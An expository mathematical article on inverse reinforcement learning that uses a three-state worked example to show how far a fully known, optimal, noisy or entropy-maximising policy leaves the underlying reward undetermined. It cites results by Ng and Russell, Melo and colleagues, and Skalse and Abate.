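# Inverse reinforcement learning from a partly known policy: what remains undetermined about the reward

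## Rewards, Q-functions and the three-state example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In IRL, an observer sees the behaviour and looks for a reward function under which it makes sense. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) repeats his formulation, in which the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of the physical environment.

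Good rewards are hard to write by hand, which is one reason to infer the reward from behaviour instead of only copying the behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 for actions that bring the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for actions that do the opposite. This leaves out merging at a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add more terms and balance them against each other. Recordings of real drivers already reflect that balance, if someone can extract it. A reward also tends to remain useful after changes in the environment that would make a copied behaviour useless.

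Behaviour never determines a single reward function. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, all actions are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. This set is now called the feasible set, and Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), point out that it is unbounded even when the observer knows the behaviour exactly. Observers usually know less than that. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira, in *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations* (2010), asked how the set of solutions changes when the information about the behaviour is noisy or incomplete.

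### The model and the example

The standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each next state s' after taking action a in state s. ("Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action.) It also has a reward function r(s,a) and a discount γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

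A policy π describes the behaviour: π(s,a) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s.

The example MDP has states 1, 2 and 3 and three actions, where action j moves the agent to state j from any state, including j itself. The discount factor is ½. Action 3 has reward 1 in every state, and the other two actions have reward 0. The reward function therefore has nine entries, one for each state-action pair, which an observer doing IRL would like to recover.

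Three quantities describe how good things are for an agent in such a problem. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value V(s) is the largest Q-value in state s, which is what the agent can expect if it makes no mistakes at all. The advantage A(s,a) is the difference Q(s,a) − V(s). It is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest, and its size is the price of a single mistake followed by perfect play. (Many papers also define these quantities for an arbitrary policy, with the agent following that policy afterwards. Here the continuation is always optimal unless the text says otherwise.)

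In the example the best plan is to move to state 3 and stay there, which yields 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Action 3 is available everywhere, so V = 2 in every state. Moving to state 1 pays nothing now and leaves the agent one step later in a state worth 2, which counts for half: Q(s,1) = 0 + ½ · 2 = 1. The same goes for state 2. Moving to state 3 gives Q(s,3) = 1 + ½ · 2 = 2. All three states have identical rows:

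| In every state | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q-function Q | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Advantage A | −1 | −1 | 0 |

### From Q-functions back to rewards

The arithmetic just done is an instance of the Bellman equation. Taking action a in state s brings in r(s,a) at once and then puts the agent in some next state s', where optimal play is worth V(s'). That value arrives one step later, so it carries a factor γ:

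Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

where E averages over the possible next states and V(s') is the largest entry of Q in state s'. Moving one term across gives the inverse Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

The right-hand side depends only on Q, γ and the transition probabilities. In the example, the equation becomes r(s,j) = Q(s,j) − ½V(j). Since V(j) = 2 for every j, subtracting ½ · 2 = 1 from each entry of the row (1, 1, 2) gives back the rewards (0, 0, 1).

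Translating rewards into Q-functions is faithful only if each reward has only one optimal Q-function and every table of Q-values is the optimal Q-function of some reward. Both conditions hold when the discount is below 1.

For a given reward, only one table Q satisfies the Bellman equation. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards determine the behaviour of large language models, starts from the standard argument for this. The right-hand side of the equation maps any table of numbers Q to a new table, r(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s',·)]. When the outputs for two different tables are subtracted, the reward terms cancel, and the maxima of two rows differ by at most the largest gap between their corresponding entries. If the distance between two tables is the largest such gap, the outputs are at most γ times as far apart as the inputs. If two tables both satisfied the equation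 for the same reward, the map would leave both unchanged, so their distance d would satisfy d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0.

The same shrinking guarantees that a solution exists, because repeated application converges to it. If the table starts with all zeros, each row of the example becomes (0, 0, 1), then (½, ½, 1½), then (¾, ¾, 1¾), and converges to (1, 1, 2). The largest error halves at each step, from 2 to 1 to ½ to ¼.

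Conversely, any table Q is the optimal Q-function of the reward r computed from it with the inverse Bellman equation. Q satisfies the Bellman equation for r by construction, and that equation has only one solution.

Any numbers will do for Q, so let its rows be (0, 4, 2) in state 1, (6, 0, 0) in state 2 and (0, 0, 2) in state 3. The values of the states are then 4, 6 and 2. Subtracting half the value of the destination from each entry gives the reward rows (−2, 1, 1), (4, −3, −1) and (−2, −3, 1). An agent with these rewards alternates between states 1 and 2, collecting 1 when it leaves state 1 and 4 when it leaves state 2. This is worth 1 + ½ · 6 = 4 from state 1 and 4 + ½ · 4 = 6 from state 2, matching the values above. In state 3 the agent stays put and collects 1 at every step, which is worth 2.

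The condition on the discount is needed because the correspondence between Q-functions and rewards would not be one-to-one at γ = 1. Adding a constant c to every entry of Q also adds c to every value, so the reward changes by c − γc. At γ = 1 this change is zero, and infinitely many Q-functions would share the same reward.

The translation between rewards and Q-values is also stable. Xu shows that changing the rewards by at most ε changes the optimal Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 2ε in the example. In the other direction, the inverse Bellman equation implies that changing the Q-values by at most ε changes the rewards by at most (1 + γ)ε, here 1½ε. The step from Q-values to behaviour is much less stable. Where two actions nearly tie, a tiny change in the reward can switch the agent from one to the other, and Xu's paper is mainly about this brittleness. For IRL, it matters more that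 this step discards information. An optimal agent's behaviour shows which Q-value in a state is the largest, but not how large it is or how far behind the others are. All the ambiguity in the reward comes from this step, not from the translation between Q and r.

The optimal Q-function determines the reward uniquely if the reward depends only on the state and the action, r(s,a). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward depend on the next state as well. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other then gives the same Q-values as a reward of ½ in both. The paper proves that the optimal Q-function determines such rewards up to changes that keep each action's expected reward fixed.

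*IQ-Learn* (2021) presents a method for imitating demonstrated behaviour that uses a version of the inverse equation for agents that act with some randomness. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, this equation pairs each reward with exactly one Q-function. The algorithm can therefore search over Q-functions directly, whereas searching over rewards would mean solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for each candidate.

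### Value, advantage and potential shaping

Each Q-value splits into the value of the state and the advantage of the action, Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a). Putting this into the inverse Bellman equation gives the form that does most of the work from here on:

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')] + A(s,a)

For the three-state example it reads

r(s,j) = V(s) − ½V(j) + A(s,j)

and with V = 2 everywhere the first two terms always come to 1. Adding the advantages (−1, −1, 0) gives back (0, 0, 1).

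V can be any number in each state. A must be zero or negative for every action, and zero for at least one action in each state, since some action must be the best. In the example, V has three free numbers and A has six (two in each state, once the best action has its zero), for a total of nine, which is also the number of entries in the reward.

Their roles differ too. Within a state, V(s) adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action, so it can never change which action comes out on top. A alone decides that. Suppose that someone adds an amount φ(s) to the value of each state and leaves A as it was. The new Q-function is V(s) + φ(s) + A(s,a). Its largest entry in each state is V(s) + φ(s), the advantages are the same as before, and so are the best actions. The reward, meanwhile, has changed by

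φ(s) − γ E[φ(s')]

This change is called potential shaping, and φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, arrived at it from a practical direction. People who train reinforcement learning agents often add extra rewards along the way as hints, and the hints sometimes teach the agent something silly. Ng and colleagues showed that hints built from the difference in potential between two states leave the optimal policy alone, and they traced some well-known bugs to hints of other kinds. (The sign is a matter of convention. Skalse and colleagues write the added term as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the same thing with Φ = −φ.)

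Adding up the extra rewards along a path explains the result. The agent receives φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁) at the first step, then γ times φ(s₁) − γφ(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except φ(s₀), so the total extra reward depends only on the starting state, and the agent's actions cannot change it.

The shaped reward can still look like a different goal altogether. Let φ be 2 in state 1 and zero in the other two states:

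| Reward after shaping | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| State 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The values are now 4, 2 and 2, but the advantages are still (−1, −1, 0) in every state, and the best plan is still to go to state 3 and stay. Someone who saw only this table would probably say that the agent likes leaving state 1 for a higher-numbered state and dislikes going back. A simpler case is φ = −2 everywhere, which reduces V to zero and makes the reward equal to the advantage, which is −1 for moving to state 1 or 2 and 0 for moving to state 3. An agent that gains 1 for going to state 3 behaves identically to one that loses 1 for going anywhere else, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

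Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any transformation that is not potential shaping may lead to a worse policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the MDP. This qualification matters in IRL because the observer usually considers one particular MDP. In the example, lowering A(1,1) from −1 to −5 reduces the reward for staying in state 1 from 0 to −4 but leaves every other entry and the optimal policy unchanged. This change is not potential shaping, because shaping leaves A unchanged. So for a fixed environment, the reward has two separate sources of freedom, since the agent's choices do not constrain V and the observations may not fully determine A.

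V remains arbitrary even when the agent's choices are random. For agents that trade reward against unpredictability over a fixed number of steps, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula of the same form, but replaces A with the logarithm of the policy and V with an arbitrary function of the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that, for this family of models in general, behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a potential.

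### What it means to know a policy in part

A policy is a table with one row of action probabilities per state. For each state, the observer may know the row exactly, have only a noisy version of it, have information about only a few of the actions, or know nothing. A policy is "partly known" when the observer's information about it has gaps of this kind.

Such gaps arise easily. In the example, an optimal agent that starts in state 3 stays there forever, so an observer never learns what it would do in state 1 or state 2, however long they watch. If it starts in state 1, it moves to state 3 and never visits state 2. Even with infinitely many demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli treat the policy as known only on its support, the states that the agent reaches from its starting state. They define sets of compatible rewards for a policy that is fixed on only a subset of the states.

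Two related problems have similar names. In the first, which Choi and Kim study, the agent cannot see which state it is in. It receives noisy observations, maintains a belief (a probability for each state it might be in), and chooses its actions based on that belief. The agent has incomplete information, but in one of the two cases Choi and Kim treat, the observer knows the agent's full policy. In the second problem, the observer does not know the transition probabilities. Such an observer could know every Q-value and still be unable to convert the Q-values to rewards, because that requires computing E[V(s')]. Arora and Doshi list incomplete perception and an incomplete model of the environment as separate extensions of IRL.

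Melo and colleagues study how perturbed, optimal and incomplete policies each constrain the possible rewards when the sets of states and actions are finite. The correspondence between rewards and Q-functions suggests that such constraints can be worked out by first finding the compatible Q-functions in each state separately, then converting them into rewards.

This order makes the problem manageable. Suppose the observer learns that action 3 is the best action in state 1. Then Q(1,3) is at least as large as Q(1,1) and Q(1,2), a condition on three numbers that involves no other state. In terms of rewards, the first of these inequalities is r(1,3) + ½V(3) ≥ r(1,1) + ½V(1), where V(1) and V(3) depend, through the agent's later actions, on rewards throughout the MDP. With Q, each state's condition applies only to its own row. Since every table of numbers is the optimal Q-function of some reward,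 any admissible row for state 1 can be combined with any admissible rows for states 2 and 3. If the observer knows nothing about a state, its row can be any three numbers.

Converting Q-functions to rewards links the states again. In the example, r(s,2) = Q(s,2) − ½V(2) for every s, so the reward for moving to state 2 from any state depends on the value of state 2. An observer who knows nothing about V(2) is therefore uncertain about these rewards, even in states where the policy is fully known.

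## When the optimal policy is known in every state

The easiest case for an observer is when the agent never makes a mistake and the observer knows what it would choose in every state, including states it would never visit. Even then, many rewards fit the agent's choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) traces this problem back to Russell's 1998 paper. But the rewards that fit can be described exactly, and the description is short enough to write out in full for the three-state example.

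### Inequalities on the reward

Suppose that the agent plays a single action in each state, and call it aₛ. The policy is optimal if no other action does better in any state. To turn this into a condition on the reward, the observer first needs the value of each state under the known policy, which satisfies

V(s) = r(s,aₛ) + γ E[V(s')]

where s' is the state that follows aₛ. This is one linear equation per state, with as many unknowns as equations, and a discount below 1 guarantees exactly one solution. V therefore depends only on the rewards for the played actions, and it does so linearly. Substituting it into "no other action does better" gives, for every state s and every action a,

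r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] ≤ V(s)

where s' is now the state that follows a. In matrix notation, let r_π be the list of rewards for the played actions and P_π the table of transition probabilities under the policy, and let r_a and P_a be the same for an agent that always takes action a. Then V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π, where I is the identity matrix, and the condition is r_a + γP_a V ≤ V for every action a. Ng and Russell derived inequalities of this kind in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for rewards that depend only on the state, and the same steps work for rewards that depend on the action too.

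The inequalities compare the policy only with one-step deviations, in which the agent takes a different action once and then returns to the policy. These comparisons are enough to show that the policy is optimal. If no one-step deviation increases the value, then V(s) is the largest Q-value in each state s, so V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. The only solution of that equation is the optimal value function, so longer deviations cannot achieve a higher value either.

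In the three-state example, let the policy be "always move to state 3". In state 3 the agent collects r(3,3) forever, so V(3) = 2r(3,3). From the other states it collects one reward on the way and then half of V(3), so V(1) = r(1,3) + r(3,3) and V(2) = r(2,3) + r(3,3). Each state has two unplayed actions, which makes six inequalities on nine numbers:

| | Moving to state 1 | Moving to state 2 |
|---|---|---|
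| From state 1 | r(1,1) ≤ ½r(1,3) + ½r(3,3) | r(1,2) ≤ r(1,3) − ½r(2,3) + ½r(3,3) |
| From state 2 | r(2,1) ≤ r(2,3) − ½r(1,3) + ½r(3,3) | r(2,2) ≤ ½r(2,3) + ½r(3,3) |
| From state 3 | r(3,1) ≤ 1½r(3,3) − ½r(1,3) | r(3,2) ≤ 1½r(3,3) − ½r(2,3) |

The three rewards for moving to state 3 appear only on the right, and nothing restricts them. Once they are chosen, each of the other six rewards has an upper bound but no lower bound. For every reward function in the set, the gap between each of these six rewards and its upper bound is the size of the advantage A(s,a). Under the true reward function, all six rewards are 0 and their upper bounds are 1, so each gap is 1.

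Since the rewards for the played actions are free, they can look unlike the behaviour they explain. Suppose moving to state 3 gives a reward of −10 from state 1, 4 from state 2 and 0 from state 3, and every other reward is 1 below its ceiling. The reward rows are then (−6, −13, −10) in state 1, (8, 1, 4) in state 2 and (4, −3, 0) in state 3. An agent with these rewards stays in state 3 with a reward of 0, although moving to state 1 would give it 4 immediately. It stays because state 1 has a value of −10, which is discounted by half to −5 and outweighs the 4. It behaves exactly like an agent whose only reward is 1 for every move to state 3.

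### The zero reward and its relatives

The zero reward makes any behaviour optimal, so it satisfies the inequalities for every policy in every MDP. Each inequality in the table becomes 0 ≤ 0. An algorithm that accepts any solution may therefore return a reward unrelated to the observed agent.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls the large number of solutions "degeneracy" and treats it as a key issue. To address it, Ng and Russell pick a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from suboptimal ones.

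Banning only the zero reward would not help much, because other rewards also make every policy optimal. Raising the six rewards for unplayed actions in the previous example to their ceilings gives the rows (−5, −12, −10), (9, 2, 4) and (5, −2, 0). Every policy is optimal for this reward, even though it looks designed for some elaborate purpose. For example, starting in state 1, an agent that goes to state 3 and stays there collects −10 and then nothing. An agent that never leaves state 1 collects −5 at every step, which also comes to −10 after discounting.

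These are the rewards whose advantage A is zero everywhere, or equivalently the zero reward after potential shaping. In the example, the value V can be any three numbers, so a three-dimensional family of rewards satisfies the inequalities for all policies at once.

### Strict and weak optimality

Ng and Russell allow the zero reward because they require only that the observed policy be one of the optimal policies. Melo and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the agent chooses among all the optimal actions in a state, and only those, with equal probability. If such an agent always moves to state 3, an observer learns that this action is optimal and that the other two are not.

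The compatible rewards are then those of the form r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')] + A(s,a), where V is arbitrary and A is zero for every played action and strictly negative for every unplayed one. Ng and Russell's reading differs only in also allowing A to be zero for unplayed actions. The strict reading rules out the zero reward and every other reward with A = 0 everywhere, unless the agent plays every action in every state.

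This requires a stronger assumption about the agent. Suppose that moving to state 2 and moving to state 3 are equally good, but the agent habitually takes the higher-numbered action. The observer would wrongly conclude that moving to state 2 is worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes strict optimality is guaranteed to infer a reward with the right optimal policies only if the agent follows that model exactly. They also show that if the assumption is weakened so that the agent may leave out some optimal actions, its policy no longer determines which policies are optimal.

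The two readings give very close sets of rewards, though. Melo and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that Ng and Russell's set is the closure of theirs, so it consists of the strictly compatible rewards and all limits of sequences of them.

First, taking limits never leads outside Ng and Russell's set. Finitely many linear conditions of the form "equal to" or "at most" define that set, and such conditions survive limits. If every reward in a sequence satisfies r(1,1) ≤ ½r(1,3) + ½r(3,3), the limit satisfies it too. (A strict inequality can fail in the limit, since 1/n is positive for every n but tends to 0.)

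Second, every reward in Ng and Russell's set is the limit of strictly compatible ones. Subtracting a positive number ε from the reward of each unplayed action doesn't change the policy's value in any state, because the agent never collects those rewards. The advantage of each unplayed action therefore falls by exactly ε, from at most 0 to at most −ε. The new reward is strictly compatible, and it approaches the original as ε shrinks to 0.

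Applying the second step to the zero reward gives a reward of 0 for moving to state 3 and −ε for anything else. The strict reading therefore excludes the zero reward but allows rewards arbitrarily close to it, so a program that searched the strict set for the smallest reward would keep shrinking its answer forever. One way to prevent this is to require every unplayed action to have an advantage of −1 or lower. This restricts only the reward's scale. There are finitely many actions, so a strictly compatible reward has a smallest gap between played and unplayed actions, and dividing the reward by that gap makes it meet the requirement without changing the optimal policy.

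### How much the policy narrows things down

Before seeing anything, the observer of the three-state example faces a nine-dimensional space of rewards. After learning the whole policy "always move to state 3", the observer still faces a nine-dimensional set, since the three values and the six advantages of unplayed actions can all still vary. Someone could change all nine entries of the true reward at once, each by less than a third, and the agent would behave exactly as before. (No ceiling in the table would fall by as much as two-thirds, and no reward would rise by as much as a third, so the gap of 1 would never close.)

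Knowing the single best action in each state thus restricts the space of rewards by inequalities, without reducing its dimension. The example has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies that play one action per state, and under the strict reading each has its own region of the space. The regions do not overlap, and they cover everything except the rewards that produce ties. An observer who learns the complete policy learns which of the 27 regions contains the reward, which is less than five bits of information about nine real numbers.

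The inequalities are also silent on how bad the unplayed actions are. Keep V = 2 in every state and compare two sets of advantages:

| In every state | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage A, first reward | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| First reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage A, second reward | −1 | −1000 | 0 |
| Second reward | 0 | −999 | 1 |

Moving to state 2 is slightly worse than moving to state 3 under the first reward, and far worse under the second. Both agents always move to state 3, so both rewards are compatible with the policy, and observing more of the same behaviour cannot favour either. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) mention two ways to resolve this ambiguity, both of which need different data: observing the agent in several environments, or observing an agent whose choices are random in a way that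 depends on the Q-values.

Ties are more informative. Suppose that in state 1 the agent moves to state 2 half the time and to state 3 the other half. Under strict optimality the two actions have the same Q-value, so A(1,2) is exactly zero, and one inequality from the table turns into an equation:

r(1,2) = r(1,3) − ½r(2,3) + ½r(3,3)

An observer who knows the three rewards on the right can now calculate the fourth, so the compatible set has eight dimensions instead of nine. In general, a state with k optimal actions removes k − 1 dimensions, so a state with only one optimal action removes none.

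If the agent is indifferent among all actions in all three states, there are six equations, and the three dimensions that remain are the values of the states. The observer then knows the reward up to potential shaping, which is as much as anyone can learn from behaviour in a single environment. But this reward is either zero or a potential shaping of zero, so knowing it does not help distinguish good policies from bad ones.

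Ties also make the inference sensitive to the agent's mistakes. If the agent never errs, seeing it take two different actions in the same state shows that both are optimal. But a single mistake could produce the same observations, and an observer who assumed the agent never errs would then wrongly require the reward to make both actions equally good.

### What the policy determines about other policies

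Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since two rewards can differ a great deal as tables and still recommend the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore ask what the compatible rewards have in common. Their Theorem 47 is that the strictly optimal policy determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations: two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state exactly when one such transformation turns the first into the second. For rewards r(s,a), it may replace V with anything and the negative advantages with any other negative numbers, but it must leave the zeros of A where they are. (Their rewards may depend on the next state as well, which adds the freedom to redistribute reward among possible next states.)

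Any compatible reward therefore leads to the right optimal policies, as long as the environment and the discount stay the same. Skalse and Abate call this perhaps obvious, because an optimal policy contains enough information to construct an optimal policy. Someone who only wants that behaviour in that environment could skip the reward and copy the policy.

A reward should be good for more than that, however. It should also rank the policies that fall short of the optimum, for instance when a robot cannot carry out the best one precisely. To see what such a ranking depends on, add up the rewards along a path, using the decomposition into value and advantage. The V terms cancel except for the first, as they do in potential shaping, and the result is

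value of a policy = V(starting state) + expected discounted sum of A(s,a) along its path

The first term is the same for all policies, so the ranking depends entirely on the advantages, and the optimal policy determines only their signs.

The two rewards in the last table can rank suboptimal policies differently. Consider a clumsy policy that moves to state 3 with probability 99% at each step and to state 2 otherwise. Under the first reward, its value is 1.98, close to the maximum of 2 and far better than the value of always moving to state 1, which is 0. Under the second reward, the penalty for state 2 is so large that the clumsy policy has a value of −18, so always moving to state 1, which still has a value of 0, is better. Someone who knew only the optimal policy could not tell which of the two rewards was correct.

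Skalse and Abate's Proposition 49 shows that, unless the environment has just one state and two actions, there are rewards with the same optimal actions that rank policies differently, whatever the transition probabilities and the discount. With one state and two actions, only one mistake is possible, so the better of two policies is the one that makes it less often, however much reward the mistake loses. A third action adds a second possible mistake, and the optimal policy doesn't determine which mistake loses more reward. A second state does the same, because a policy that errs only in state 1 may be better or worse than one that errs only in state 2.

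A few policies do determine the ranking in larger environments. If there is one state with three actions and the agent plays two of them, those two are equally good and the third is the only possible mistake. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies are equally good. Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal.

They also show that two rewards rank all policies in the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, a positive scale factor and redistribution among next states. In the three-state example, determining the complete ranking would therefore require knowing the six advantages up to a common factor. That leaves five ratios to determine, and the policy "always move to state 3" provides none of them. Skalse and Abate expect the disagreement between rankings to be large in typical cases, but they do not attempt to calculate it exactly, which would be difficult.

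### Treating the whole set as the answer

Ng and Russell described the feasible set of solutions and then used heuristics to select one. Metelli and colleagues instead estimate the set itself, and regard an IRL algorithm as a rule for choosing one of its members. This lets them ask how well the data determine the set, whichever rule someone uses afterwards.

Their explicit formula for the set is the decomposition into V and A under the weak reading, so the set includes the zero reward. They add that the observed policy is the only optimal one if A is strictly negative for every unplayed action. This is true if the policy plays one action in each state, but if the agent mixes two tied actions, any other mixture of the two is also optimal.

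To measure the error in an estimated set of rewards, Metelli and colleagues call two sets close if every reward in each is close to some reward in the other. The error comes from mistakes about the policy and mistakes about the transition probabilities. If the expert plays one action per state, the policy error disappears once the observer has seen the expert act once in every state. In the three-state example this takes three observations, and further demonstrations add nothing. If the observer also has to estimate the transition probabilities, the error from those estimates remains, and it shrinks as they improve.

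Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, credit this proposal with giving theoretical work on IRL a common framework. They also point out that the feasible set is practical to learn only when there are few states and actions, and that a reward is either in it or not, with no degrees of compatibility. Suppose that moving from state 3 to state 2 gave a reward of 1.001 instead of 0, with the other eight rewards as before. An optimal agent would then alternate between states 3 and 2, so this reward is not in the feasible set of "always move to state 3". Yet an agent that follows that policy from state 3 gets a return of 2, and the best possible return is about 2.0013. Lazzati and colleagues propose to grade rewards by this shortfall, and on their scale this one is almost perfectly compatible.

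## When a noisy version of the policy is known

An optimal agent never takes the actions that are worse than the best one, so watching it cannot show how much worse they are. An agent that takes them now and then gives the observer something to measure. Melo and colleagues assume that such an agent chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its Q-value:

π(s,a) = exp(ηQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(s,b))

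The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b in state s, so the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number η sets the amount of noise. When η is close to 0, the agent chooses almost at random, and as η grows, the policy approaches the strictly optimal one. Many papers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational. For now, suppose the observer knows η and every probability in the table π exactly.

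### From probabilities to advantages

Melo and colleagues' Lemma 2 is that two Q-functions produce the same noisy policy exactly when their difference depends only on the state.

One direction takes a line. If Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + φ(s), every numerator in state s gains the same factor exp(ηφ(s)), the denominator gains it too, and the two cancel. For the other direction, write Z(s) for the denominator and take logarithms:

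ln π(s,a) = ηQ(s,a) − ln Z(s)

If Q' gives the same policy with denominator Z', then ηQ(s,a) − ln Z(s) = ηQ'(s,a) − ln Z'(s). Rearranging gives Q'(s,a) − Q(s,a) = [ln Z'(s) − ln Z(s)]/η, so the difference between Q' and Q depends only on the state.

The value V(s) is the Q-value of the most probable action, so subtracting it removes ln Z(s) and leaves the advantage:

A(s,a) = [ln π(s,a) − max ln π(s,·)]/η

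The reward formula from the earlier cases then has only one unknown left, the value of each state:

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')] + [ln π(s,a) − max ln π(s,·)]/η

In the three-state example, let η be ln 2, about 0.69, so that exp(ηQ) is 2 to the power Q. The Q-values (1, 1, 2) become weights of 2, 2 and 4, and the agent moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. The observer can recover A from these probabilities. Action 1 is half as likely as action 3, so the difference of their logarithms is −ln 2, and dividing by η gives −1. The same holds for action 2, so every row of A is (−1, −1, 0), which matches the Q-values minus their maximum.

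Observing the noisy policy leaves a three-dimensional set of possible rewards, compared with nine dimensions for the optimal policy. Each of the noisy policy's three rows has two free probabilities, so the policy gives six equations, which remove six dimensions.

The six equations fix every advantage, so this observer can also rank the suboptimal policies, which the observer of the optimal policy cannot. Skalse and Abate prove in general (Theorem 45 and Corollary 48) that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution among next states, neither of which changes the ranking of policies.

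### Why mistakes reveal more than perfect play

Under the noise formula, how often an agent makes a mistake shows how much value the mistake loses. With η = ln 2, each unit of lost value halves the probability of an action relative to the best one. In the earlier example, an optimal agent behaved the same under two rewards, one with a loss of 1 for moving to state 2 and the other with a loss of 1000. A noisy agent with the first reward moves to state 2 a quarter of the time. With the second reward, it almost never moves there, and it moves to states 1 and 3 with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔.

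When the observer has to estimate the probabilities, though, both too little noise and too much make A harder to estimate. If η is ten times as large, each of the two mistakes has a probability of 1 in 1026, and the observer will see no mistakes in 100 visits to a state about four times out of five. If η is a tenth as large, the three probabilities are nearly equal, and dividing by a small η magnifies every sampling error. After 100 visits, the estimate of A(s,1) then has a standard error of about 3.5, compared with 0.35 when η = ln 2.

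### Agents that plan for their own noise

The Q-values of the noisy agent described so far assume that it will act perfectly from the next step onwards, even though it will keep making mistakes. A second model, maximum causal entropy, removes this inconsistency. Its agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. The bonus is 1/η times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Skalse and Abate give a reason to think that people behave a little like this. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would add more time than the faster route saves.

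The formula for the policy looks the same, but with a different Q-function inside it. The "soft" Q-function is the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, and the soft value v takes the place of the maximum:

v(s) = (1/η) ln Σ_b exp(ηQ_soft(s,b))

Since exp(ηv(s)) is exactly the denominator of the policy, ln π(s,a) = η(Q_soft(s,a) − v(s)), and the reward is

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s')] + ln π(s,a)/η

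Cao and colleagues prove that this formula gives all the compatible rewards, provided that every action has positive probability. By their Theorem 1, for each v there is exactly one reward under which the agent has the soft value v and follows the observed policy. The main step is to show that the agent's actual soft value cannot differ from the chosen v. In the state where the difference is lowest, the Bellman equation makes it at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative. In the state where it is highest, it is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. As in the count above, they find that with n states and k actions, the policy supplies n(k − 1) of the nk numbers in the reward, leaving n free.

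Skalse and Abate's Theorem 46 agrees, except that it also allows reward to be redistributed among next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the reward may also vary freely on anything the agent does with probability zero.

A popular family of methods assumes that π(s,a) is proportional to exp(r(s,a)). Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to choosing a constant v, as if the agent cared only about the immediate reward. Any v fits the observed behaviour, so the data provide no reason to prefer a constant one.

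The two reward formulas have the same shaping terms, V(s) − γ E[V(s')], written with V in one and v in the other. They differ only in whether they subtract the largest logarithm in each state. For a given policy, the two sets of rewards are therefore parallel, in that shifting every reward in one set by the same table, max ln π(s,·)/η, produces the other. The sets are identical only if that table is itself a potential shaping. In the three-state example, this happens exactly when the agent's most probable action has the same probability in every state.

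An entropy-maximising agent with the true reward follows the policy with ¼, ¼ and ½ in every row. Its soft Q-values are (2, 2, 3), which give the same three probabilities as (1, 1, 2). Its soft value in every state is 4, of which 1 is discounted expected reward (½ per step) and 3 is discounted entropy bonus (1½ per step).

Now suppose that the observer sees this policy instead, still with η = ln 2:

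| Observed probabilities | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| State 2 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| State 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The two models lead to different conclusions about what is best in state 1:

| Inferred advantage in state 1 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around the optimal Q-function | −2.32 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Maximum causal entropy | −2.65 | −0.46 | 0 |

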